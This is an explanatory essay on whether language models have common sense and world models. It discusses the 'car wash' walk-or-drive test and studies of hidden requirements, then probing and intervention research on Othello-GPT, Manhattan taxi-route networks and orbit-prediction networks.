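Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes an informal test by Opper, a company that gives software developers access to many AI models through one service. Opper asked 53 models the question with no other instructions, and each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Eleven chose "drive". Opper then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models), 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right.

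The usual argument for walking was that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Some correct answers came with reasons that were no better. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on the first run because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the next ten runs it made the same argument and chose "walk" every time. So a count of correct answers overstates how well some models reasoned.

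Defenders of the models said people would get the question wrong too. Opper had a polling firm, Rapidata, offer the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better than that over ten runs.

The human figure is a poor guide to what people know, though. Wunderlich says the respondents had "two buttons and no time to think". Suppose everyone who thought about the question got it right, and everyone else pressed a button at random. Half of the random answers would be wrong, so 57% of respondents would have to have answered at random to produce the figure. That is a large share, but nobody measured how many actually did.

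The models may have answered too quickly as well. In IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the IBM scientist Chris Hay says that the models that failed were typically small or had their "thinking" setting switched off. This setting lets a model write out its reasoning before it answers.

Other people blamed the question's wording, which doesn't specify where the car is. If the car were already at the car wash, walking would make sense. But few people would read the question that way, and the models' reasons rarely suggest that they did. Claude Opus 4.5 did recommend walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, without explaining how the car would get there. Jo tested this objection by telling a model that the car was parked in the user's driveway, and the model still recommended walking most of the time.

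### How much the distance mattered

Opper recorded which answer each model chose, but not how close it came to choosing the other one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured this for seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Their three questions, each in six wordings, were about getting a car washed 100 metres away, filling its tank 50 metres away, and replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. They counted "drive" as correct for all three. Together, six of the models preferred it on only 9 of their 108 prompts.

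The tyre question is a doubtful choice because driving on a flat tyre is a bad idea, and Li and colleagues list it elsewhere as an example of a plan that won't work. But without that question, the six models score worse, with 3 right answers out of 72.

To measure the strength of a preference, the researchers read off the probability that the model's next word would be "walk" and the probability that it would be "drive". They then calculated the log-odds:

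s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means "walk" is the more likely word, a negative score means "drive" is, and zero means the two are equally likely. Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged +2.2 on the car wash question. Since e^2.2 is about 9, the model was about nine times as likely to answer "walk" as "drive".

Next, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. The distance should decide the answer for the coffee shop but make no difference for the car wash, because the car has to be there no matter how near the car wash is.

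In every model, the preference for walking to the car wash weakened with distance, much as it did for coffee. Qwen3.5-27B scored +6.1 for coffee 10 metres away, or odds of about 450 to 1 in favour of walking, and +2.4 for a car wash at the same distance, or about 11 to 1. Mentioning the car wash therefore greatly reduced the preference for walking but did not reverse it. The model still preferred walking to a car wash 800 metres away and switched to driving at one kilometre.

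The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, preferred "drive" on 16 of its 18 prompts. But the car wash shifted its score by an average of 2.5, about the same as the 2.4 for Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-OSS-120B got the question right because its preference for walking was already weak, even when the trip was for coffee. In Opper's test, which used a different set-up, the same model was right in one of ten runs.

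Li and colleagues conclude that the unstated requirement shifts the decision without settling it. This fits their results, but the shift doesn't prove that the models knew why the car mattered. The word "car" often appears near "drive" in text, and that association alone could have raised the score for driving. The researchers also made each model answer without writing any reasoning first, so the scores don't show how it would have answered after reasoning.

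### Taking the requirement away

A model can also get the car wash question right by favouring whichever option seems more cautious. A tester can check for this by changing the errand to one that doesn't need the car, such as buying a gift card at the car wash. A model that had noticed why the car mattered will recommend walking, while one that simply favours driving will still recommend driving.

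Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions on this plan. In one pair the only difference is whether the object is a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp. They call the collection CORE-100. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on each answer. A model's selectivity is the difference between how often it chooses the more demanding option, such as driving, when the requirement applies and how often it chooses that option when the requirement doesn't. A model that always says "drive" gets zero. These are the results for five of the ten models they tested, and for the human judges:

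| | Chose the demanding option when it was needed | Chose it when it was not needed | Selectivity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 82.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 61.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 41.0 |
| Human judges | 96.5% | 9.8% | 86.7 |

All ten models made the second kind of mistake more often than they missed a real requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one, yet it came fourth for selectivity. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because the same judgements were also used to filter the test questions. Even so, the 96.5% figure suggests that attentive people seldom miss such a requirement, so many of the wrong answers Rapidata collected were probably hasty.

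The models that missed requirements did so mostly when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. GPT-5.4 got only 47% of these questions right, but made no mistakes on any other kind of requirement. On average, models answered "drive" only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every question of this kind right, so not all language models have this weakness.

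### What a change of prompt can do

If a model fails because it lacks a fact, rewording the instructions shouldn't help unless the new wording supplies the fact. Jo tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the car wash 100 metres away. In one version of the prompt, Jo described the user, her Honda Civic and where it was parked. In another, Jo left out these facts and told the model to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo repeated the second version on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, then placed the same four steps inside the much longer prompt of an interview-coaching product for job seekers.

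| Prompt | Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Facts about the user and her car | Sonnet 4.5 | 6 of 20 |
| The four steps | Sonnet 4.5 | 17 of 20 |
| The four steps | Sonnet 4.6 | 100 of 100 |
| The four steps inside the long prompt, first user profile | Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 |
| The four steps inside the long prompt, second user profile | Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 20 |

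The four steps contain no information about cars, but they helped far more than the facts did. Jo credits the second step, in which the model has to state the task. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

Jo argues that performance collapsed with the long prompt because instructions such as "Lead with specifics" made the model answer before it had reasoned. In a separate trial, the model's response began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, established that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving.

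That example is striking but not typical of the experiment. With the first user profile, none of the 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, even after the model had committed to an answer. The long prompt also told the model to act as a job candidate and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, and Jo did not test prompts of intermediate length. So the study shows that the surrounding instructions can stop a model from using what it knows, but not which instructions did so. It also covers only one question and one family of models.

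Li and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about prompts that seem to fix the problem. They tried three such prompts, including one that asked for a list of everything the goal required, on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, by about four percentage points. A prompt that makes a model look for hidden requirements can also make it find requirements that aren't there. The four steps may have had the same side effect, which Jo could not have detected by asking only the version in which driving is right.

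### Impossible tasks with plenty of numbers

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, looked for the same weakness in a wider range of tasks. They call it salience bias, meaning that conspicuous details distract a model from an unstated condition. Each of their 1,145 questions is a request for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and includes numbers that invite a calculation. A model passed only if it pointed out the problem and did not produce a plan.

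Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 12 models, at 54.8%, and eight scored below 30%. These rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers rewrote their questions until a strong model failed them and kept only those it failed. Models also did worse as the number of irrelevant figures in a question increased, which is a more informative result.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had the relevant knowledge but the framing of the task suppressed it. Their main evidence comes from answers in which a model noticed the problem and went ahead anyway. When they asked four models about the same facts without the surrounding task, the models answered correctly in over 90% of these cases.

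This is weaker support than it seems, because a model that has just mentioned a problem obviously knows about it. The researchers didn't repeat this check on answers that never mentioned a problem, which were much more common for some models. About 60% of DeepSeek R1's answers never mentioned a problem, compared with 16% in which it noticed the problem and complied.

They also found that telling two models to check first whether a task was possible improved their scores on the whole test. This is better evidence that the models had the knowledge to notice some of the problems they had missed. But every task in the test was impossible, so a model that had only become more likely to call any task impossible would have improved too.

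### Having knowledge and using it

A model lacks knowledge of a fact if no fair way of asking brings it out. It has the knowledge but fails to use it if it can state the fact when asked, yet answers as if it didn't know it when the fact matters. It is hard to ask without giving the answer away. After Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases. But that question nearly gives away the objection to walking. The four-step prompt is better evidence because it only makes the model state the user's goal.

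So Sonnet 4.5 probably had the fact and failed to use it. It was one of the 33 models that always failed Opper's test, so Wunderlich may be wrong to write that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to those models. The same can't be assumed of the other 32, since nobody tried all of them with other prompts.

The distinction matters for the common-sense objection because the remedies differ. If a model lacks a fact, more training can supply it, or a person can write it down, as Cyc's staff did. If the model has the fact but doesn't use it, it needs a way to retrieve it at the right time. That is a version of the frame problem in its wider sense, and adding facts doesn't solve it. Sonnet 4.5 still answered "walk" in 14 of 20 cases when Jo had told it exactly where the car was.

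### Correct definitions and wrong examples

In June 2025, about eight months before the car wash question spread, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) reported a similar gap between what models could explain and what they could do. Their paper, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, names the gap after the sham villages supposedly built to impress visitors. In its opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then fills a blank in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. When asked, it recognises that the word doesn't rhyme.

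They first argue that a teacher can use a few questions to test whether a student understands haiku because people misunderstand it in only a few ways. A student who thinks the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven will get every example wrong in the same way.

Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as right (1) or wrong (0). The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets the whole keystone set right but its interpretation f differs from f*, so it is wrong about something else. If models can be wrong in ways that people never are, an exam that shows whether a person understands a concept may not show whether a model does.

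The researchers used definitions as their keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, they set three further tasks:

- **Classifying.** The model decided whether something was an example of the concept, and was wrong about 28% of the time.
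- **Generating.** It produced an example that met certain conditions, and failed 40% of the time.
- **Editing.** It changed something so that it became an example or stopped being one, and failed 40% of the time.

The paper gives the first rate as 0.55 because it doubles the classification errors, so that 1 corresponds to guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look worse, and halves all three rates. But Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the first, so the 40% figures need no correction.

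The post's stronger objection is that people also learn definitions they can't apply, as students often do before exams. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the models' mistakes, and they give examples, but they didn't test people on the same tasks. The post suggests that people would fail less than 20 to 30% of the time, which is plausible but unmeasured. Some of the classification errors may also be matters of opinion, since the examples of psychological bias came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

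Another of their experiments avoids most of these problems. They asked each model for an example of a concept, or for something that wasn't one, and then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. The model checks its own work, so no outside grader is needed. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, which reason in steps before answering, did so only about 2% of the time. So even in 2025 this kind of inconsistency was not inherent to language models, though R1 applied the concepts no better than the others did.

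### Is unused knowledge understanding?

Critics can say that they predicted these results. On their view, understanding what a car wash is requires connecting it with cars, trips and the reasons people make them, so that the relevant fact comes up when it is needed. A model that can state the fact but plans the trip without it has a collection of separate facts. Marcus and Davis's definition of common sense already required knowledge in a form that a system could use in new situations, so critics haven't added this condition to rescue their argument.

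People have the same gap. This is the usual reply to the objection, but it is a weaker defence of the models than it may seem. We don't say that a student understands the sunk cost fallacy if they can recite its definition but can't recognise a case of it. If models are like that student, the comparison with people supports the critics.

The reply works better for the car wash. If a friend said "walk", we would think she hadn't been listening, not that she didn't understand car washes. We would think so because she would see the mistake as soon as someone questioned it, and would rarely make it again. Sonnet 4.5 nearly always corrected itself when challenged, but in a new conversation it made the same mistake again 20 times out of 20, which would worry us in a person.

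Repeated failure of this kind is good evidence that a model connects facts poorly, and critics are right to count it against the model's common sense. It isn't evidence that the model has no understanding of cars, because a short instruction containing no facts about cars was enough to produce the right answer. The results differ too much between models to support a general conclusion about language models. On an ability-based account, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as the human judges at telling when a hidden requirement applied, and Llama 4 Scout was much worse.

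### After the question became famous

Later answers to the original question are hard to interpret. IBM Think quotes another IBM scientist, Marina Danilevsky, as saying that the car wash question no longer works because it is on Reddit and has "been learned". Models can also look it up. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later discussion between six models, all six ended up choosing "drive". One of them, Sonar Pro, had changed its answer after reading the others' answers, and it referred to web pages that called the question an "AI test".

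Five of six models chose "drive" in another Opper poll, including GPT-5.2, which had been wrong all ten times in February. One answer is not enough to show that the model had improved, and the settings may have been different.

Li and colleagues collected their CORE-100 answers in July 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest public models at the end of the year. Both models would very likely get the original question right, since Claude Opus 4.6 already did so every time in February. But a correct answer from them would now be weak evidence of common sense, because the question and its answer have circulated widely online for months.

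Pairs of questions are more useful, since a model that has memorised "drive" will also give that answer when the errand is to buy a gift card. They don't solve the problem for long, though, because Li and colleagues are publishing their 100 pairs with the answers, and developers may end up training future models on those too.

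## Othello moves, taxi routes and orbits: looking for a world model inside a network

Even an entirely new question tests only a model's answers, but on a model-based account, understanding depends on what is inside the model. Researchers can look there directly if the network is small and its world is simple enough to describe completely, and they have done so with networks that learned from board games, taxi routes and planetary orbits. These networks received only sequences and were trained only to predict the next item. A critic would expect such training to produce a large stock of correlations, while a defender would expect it to produce a world model, at least sometimes.

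### How a probe works

As a network processes a sequence, each layer passes on a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses one of these lists to predict a fact about the world, such as whether a certain square on a board is empty. To train it, researchers run the network on many games, save the activations and pair them with the true state of the square. They adjust the probe's weights but not the network's, then test the probe on new games.

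The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies the activations x by a table of weights W to get a score for each possible answer, then picks the answer with the highest score. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer of units, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A car's speedometer shows its speed accurately, yet bending the needle won't slow the car down. A powerful probe may also work out the board itself, since a good enough program could do so from a plain list of moves. If a nonlinear probe does this, its accuracy isn't evidence that the network has worked out the board. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about the first Othello results.

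To test whether the network uses a fact that a probe can detect, researchers intervene by changing the activations partway through the calculation so that the probe detects a different fact. They then let the network finish and check whether its output changes to match. Bending the speedometer needle doesn't change a car's speed, but warming a thermostat's sensor with your hand does change the heating, because the heating depends on the sensor's reading.

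### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are occupied at the start. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't make it obvious whose disc is on each square.

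Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square players can fill. Nobody gave it the rules, showed it a board or told it which squares were next to each other. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 110,000 championship games.

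The network's top-rated move was illegal only 0.01% of the time when it was trained on random games and 5.17% when it was trained on championship games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this. The researchers trained another copy without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. When tested on games with that opening, the copy still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

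They then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the shares of squares the probes got wrong, at the best layer of each network:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The first row is a check on the probes. The nonlinear probe got a quarter of the squares wrong on an untrained network, so most of its later success must come from what the network learned in training.

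The interventions are stronger evidence. For 1,000 positions, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They then compared the network's new predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missing moves and illegal ones as errors. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards could not have appeared in training, so the network was not relying on memorised moves that usually follow them.

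Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a simpler, linear probe also works. Their probe classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. It reached 99.6% accuracy, against 75% for a linear probe of colours. A black disc counts as "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a probe must combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is to recover its colour, which a linear probe can't do. The network doesn't need to track colours, since legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move.

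This also made the intervention simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added one list of numbers to the activations at each layer:

x′ = x + αd

Here d is the probe's direction for "mine" on that square, and α sets the size of the push. The push reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. A similar push towards "empty", which erased discs, reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

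*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether the probe detects flipped discs or mostly just who played where. It compares the probe with a simplified board on which no disc ever changes colour. The linear probe closes 92% of the gap between that board's score and a perfect score, so the activations must include the results of the flips.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports similar board features in seven language models, so the finding isn't limited to one network. In *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers trained each network on several games with different rules. A board probe for one game worked nearly as well for editing the network's representation of the board in another.

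### A board made from rules of thumb

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a post on LessWrong, offers a best guess that the network works out the board using a large collection of local rules, though the investigators could not rule out a compact method alongside them. For example, if the latest move was on A4, and B4 and C4 already hold discs, one unit pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't carry over to similar rows elsewhere on the board. It is also sometimes wrong, because a disc on B4 or C4 may belong to the other player, and later layers then have to correct it. Hundreds of other units each respond to patterns that make one particular move legal.

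This network's local rules jointly produce a board that is right for more than 99% of squares, and its moves depend on that board. But a critic can fairly say that the network never learned the rule of Othello, which takes a sentence to state and applies everywhere on the board. The network represents the current state well, but its representation of how the state changes is clumsy.

The clumsiness may come from the network's design. A person turns over discs after every move, but the network has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it can't replay a game one move at a time. A commenter on the post suggests that many local rules may be close to the best such a network can do.

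Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the full board became correct. Few squares are empty at that stage of the game, so a simpler test may be enough. Editing the board representation still changed the network's moves late in the game, so it seems to use both the board and a simpler method.

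*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as evidence of understanding. The network counts against Bender and Koller's claim that their octopus could only memorise, since it received only strings and found much of the structure that produced them. But Bender and Koller can accept this and still deny that the network knows what a disc is. Any other game with the same structure would produce the same strings, so nothing in the training identifies the game as Othello. The strings are also much more regular than ordinary text, since every one follows a few exact rules.

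### Two tests on the streets of Manhattan

A high rate of legal moves can be misleading, as Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Suppose players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A move is legal if the chosen column has space left. A program that picks columns at random and keeps track of nothing makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

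They wanted tests that such a program would fail, and tried them on networks trained to predict taxi routes. They used records of real rides to build routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route had a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-east. One network learned from the shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after imaginary traffic changed the distances, and one from routes that wandered at random.

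The tests are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. It implies that two states are different only if some continuation is legal from one but not from the other. For a taxi, a state is its current intersection and destination.

The compression test takes two routes that lead to the same state. The same continuations are possible after either route, so the network should treat the two alike. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after the first route and checked whether the network gave every turn in them a probability above 1% after the second. If even one turn did not meet that threshold, the pair failed the test.

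The distinction test compares two routes that lead to different states. Some continuations are legal after the first route but not after the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the differences in the network's predictions that match real differences in which continuations are legal.

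| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds location | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random wandering | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The figures in the first column are rounded, since no network was perfect. The network trained on the shortest routes found the shortest path between new pairs of places 97% of the time. But it usually failed to treat two routes to the same place alike, or to tell different places apart.

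The recall score may be unfairly low for a network that has seen only shortest routes. Such a network will give a low probability to any turn that leads away from the destination, even a legal one, so it could reject many legal continuations while having a perfect map.

Detours are a better test of that network, because they require it to recover and not to approve of pointless turns. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a possible way to the destination. These are the shares of valid routes:

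| Turns replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 steps, so replacing 1% of turns would affect roughly a third of routes. Roughly a third failed. A single detour often seems to have been enough to make the model fail, whereas a driver with a usable map of Manhattan can get round one closed street.

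The researchers also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. Their program kept the real intersections and added streets as the routes required. When a route included an illegal turn, the program added a made-up street, choosing the one that let the route continue longest. The map from the random-wandering network had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers above the streets below. For comparison, the researchers also drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate, and it was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's map was incoherent, rather than correct with a few slips.

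### The map inside the taxi network

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. A driver with a perfect map who has lost count of the blocks will also try to turn into a street that isn't there. Her mistakes won't look random, because they depend on where she believes she is. So the strange map could come from either a bad map inside the network or a good one combined with a poor sense of position.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-wandering network. They found a direction in its activations for each intersection and used these directions to tell where the taxi was, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they added the direction for one intersection and gave the network a turn to make, activity increased most along the direction for the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets. The correct direction was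 among the five that increased most for 93.3% of streets.

They also found what they call a goal compass, a part of the activations that encodes the bearing of the destination. Pushing it north or south made the taxi head that way. Removing it left the turns legal but made distant destinations very hard to reach. So the network uses separate mechanisms to find legal turns and to choose between them.

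The failures came from interference between intersections, because the network stores thousands of them as overlapping directions in a small part of its activations. On long trips, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the interference grows, until a wrong intersection can affect the next turn. The trips that produced the strange map had a median of 32 moves between start and destination, compared with 9 in training. Even so, the taxi took an illegal turn on only 8.5% of them. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the interference, the probability of an illegal turn fell by 63 to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

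The researchers also re-examined the compression test. The network failed it on 94 of 146 pairs of routes, but its activations gave the correct shared intersection after both routes in every pair. The network failed because the rest of the journey was too hard. When the researchers moved the destination further away without changing the two routes, the compression score fell from 98% to 17%.

This is a good reply for that network, because it rests on interventions and explains the original failures. It is much weaker for the network trained on shortest routes, which also failed to tell places apart and broke down after far fewer detours. The reply does show that incoherent behaviour need not mean an incoherent map. But a sound map doesn't make the first network a reliable driver, because it still makes illegal turns, just as the model that advised walking was wrong even though it could state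 why the car had to be at the car wash. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) adds that training a network to predict several steps ahead, rather than one, improves compression on the taxi routes.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that it moves along an ellipse. Newton explained the ellipse with a law that also covers falling apples and tides. The force between two bodies is

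F = G·m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The force pulls each body straight towards the other.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network could go from predicting orbits, as Kepler did, to learning the laws that explain them, as Newton did. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving round a sun and trained a network to predict the next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position, including in solar systems it had not been trained on.

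They tested the network by retraining it slightly on a new task and seeing how it generalised. They call this an "inductive bias probe", but unlike the probes above, it changes the network's own weights. A physicist who knows Newton's mechanics needs only a few examples to work out forces, so a network that has learned the same mechanics should learn the task easily. The researchers gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system and had it predict the rest, which it did badly.

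They then trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems. A program that searches for formulas looked for the law that best described the network's answers in five different samples. It found five different laws, including these two:

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Neither makes physical sense. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search did not cause the error.

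The comparison model had one large advantage, though. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path, since light and heavy bodies fall alike. A network that sees only positions therefore has little chance of working out the mass. This makes the task harder than it looks but can't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance.

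### Two explanations for the missing law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received its coordinates. The original researchers had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. Neighbouring bins began with unrelated random numbers, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. The network couldn't calculate an inverse-square force because it couldn't measure distance.

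Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which the first study had tried and found worked less well. With this approach, small errors build up from one prediction to the next, sometimes sending the planet into the sun. Adding a little noise to the past positions during training fixed this, because the network learned to cope with imperfect input.

Newton's law still did not appear when the network could see 100 past positions. Its activations instead contained the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, as if it were fitting Kepler's curve and continuing it. The researchers then let a network see only the two latest positions, which are enough for Newton's method. For a short time step Δt,

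r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²

where r(t) is the planet's position and a(t) is its acceleration due to gravity. A linear probe now accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the force, compared with about 90% for the network with the longer view.

So a network can learn to represent the force, but this one needed help from people who already knew that two positions were enough. Its task was also easier, because every planet orbited a sun with the same gravitational strength. The network that saw more past positions made better long-range predictions, so training for prediction alone does not favor Newton's method here.

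Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the original test is flawed in a different way, because retraining a network can destroy what the test is supposed to measure. When they repeated the orbit experiment, retraining made the network drop features that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. That would explain why the formulas left out distance. When they left the network's weights unchanged, a linear probe recovered the inverse-square pattern.

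This doesn't fit easily with Liu and colleagues' finding that the original network measured distance poorly, though the two explanations may apply to different layers or versions. Both replies also rely on probes, so they give clearer evidence that a network contains the force than that it uses it. The first study's practical concern was that if a little retraining wipes out a network's physics, people can't count on it when they adapt the network to a new problem.

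### Why the results differ

The training data explains part of the difference. The taxi researchers ran their two tests on both versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 98% for compression and at least 99% for distinction, while the version trained on championship games scored 0% for compression and 27% for distinction recall. When the researchers replaced 10% of each version's moves with random legal ones, the random-game version still played 97% of its games legally, compared with 5% for the championship version.

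Random games and random wandering include many situations that no expert or sensible driver would get into, so a network has to keep track of the state to predict which moves are legal. They also supplied far more training data, and that could explain the results too. But the second taxi network trained on ten times as many routes as the first, all of them sensible, and did no better, which is evidence that variety was more important than quantity. This matters for language models because people write with a purpose, like the experts and drivers, though the web is much more varied than a set of championship games.

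The choice of test matters just as much. In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues gave random labels to Othello boards, retrained networks on a few examples and checked whether each network gave the same label to different games that had reached the same board. They tried five types of network. The transformer, the type used for Othello-GPT and most language models, did no better after learning to play legally than an untrained one. The other four types improved, but none scored above 0.7 out of 1. All five tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi network, which represented intersections with the same legal turns by similar directions. They consider it useful, because a taxi that mistakes one such intersection for another can still make a legal turn. But a network that groups states this way has organised them around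 one task, and it may have to regroup them for another.

Larger language models showed a related inconsistency in 2024. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, however, it allowed the same further clues after both only 21% of the time. Newer models may do much better, but the result shows that a model can give a correct final answer without a stable grasp of the steps before it.

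The studies also set different standards for how complete a world model must be. Othello-GPT needs to represent only the board and the legal moves, whereas the orbit network had to represent a law that took people thousands of years to find. Kepler would have failed the test with forces, but he still had a model of the planets. An ellipse with a planet moving round it represents a state and how it changes, which is all that the definition of a world model requires. Mitchell and Krakauer put Kepler between Ptolemy and Newton on a scale of growing understanding, and the orbit network probably belongs near him. The results refute the claim that predicting sequences can produce only surface correlations, but they don't support the claim that good predictions always come from a deep model.

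### Is a world model enough?

Another objection is that even if a network has a world model, that isn't the same as understanding. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that tracking objects, their states and the rules by which they change still falls short of human understanding. They don't say that AI systems can't understand.

Their first example is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes that stand up again after falling. Someone sets out 641 dominoes as the input, and the falling chains test whether 641 has a divisor other than 1 and itself. One domino falls only if the chains find such a divisor, and it never falls. The best explanation is that 641 is prime, a fact that no domino represents. With a model that tracked every domino, one could still predict that this domino stays up, and explain it by pointing out that its neighbours never fell either.

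An obvious reply is to include "641 is prime" among the states of the model. Gupta and Pruthi answer that this makes the theory impossible to refute, since its defenders can explain away any failure by adding a richer state. That is a real danger if people add states only in theory, but in a trained network researchers can look for the state and may fail to find it. They can train a probe for "has a divisor", change the activations, and see whether the network now predicts that the other chain will fall. Othello-GPT is a small example. Its "mine" and "yours" are more abstract than the colours of the discs, and the experiments could have shown that the network did not use them.

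Still, the example shows that "it has a world model" is an incomplete answer, because a perfect model of the dominoes can leave out what the machine is for. We also have to ask what the model's states represent.

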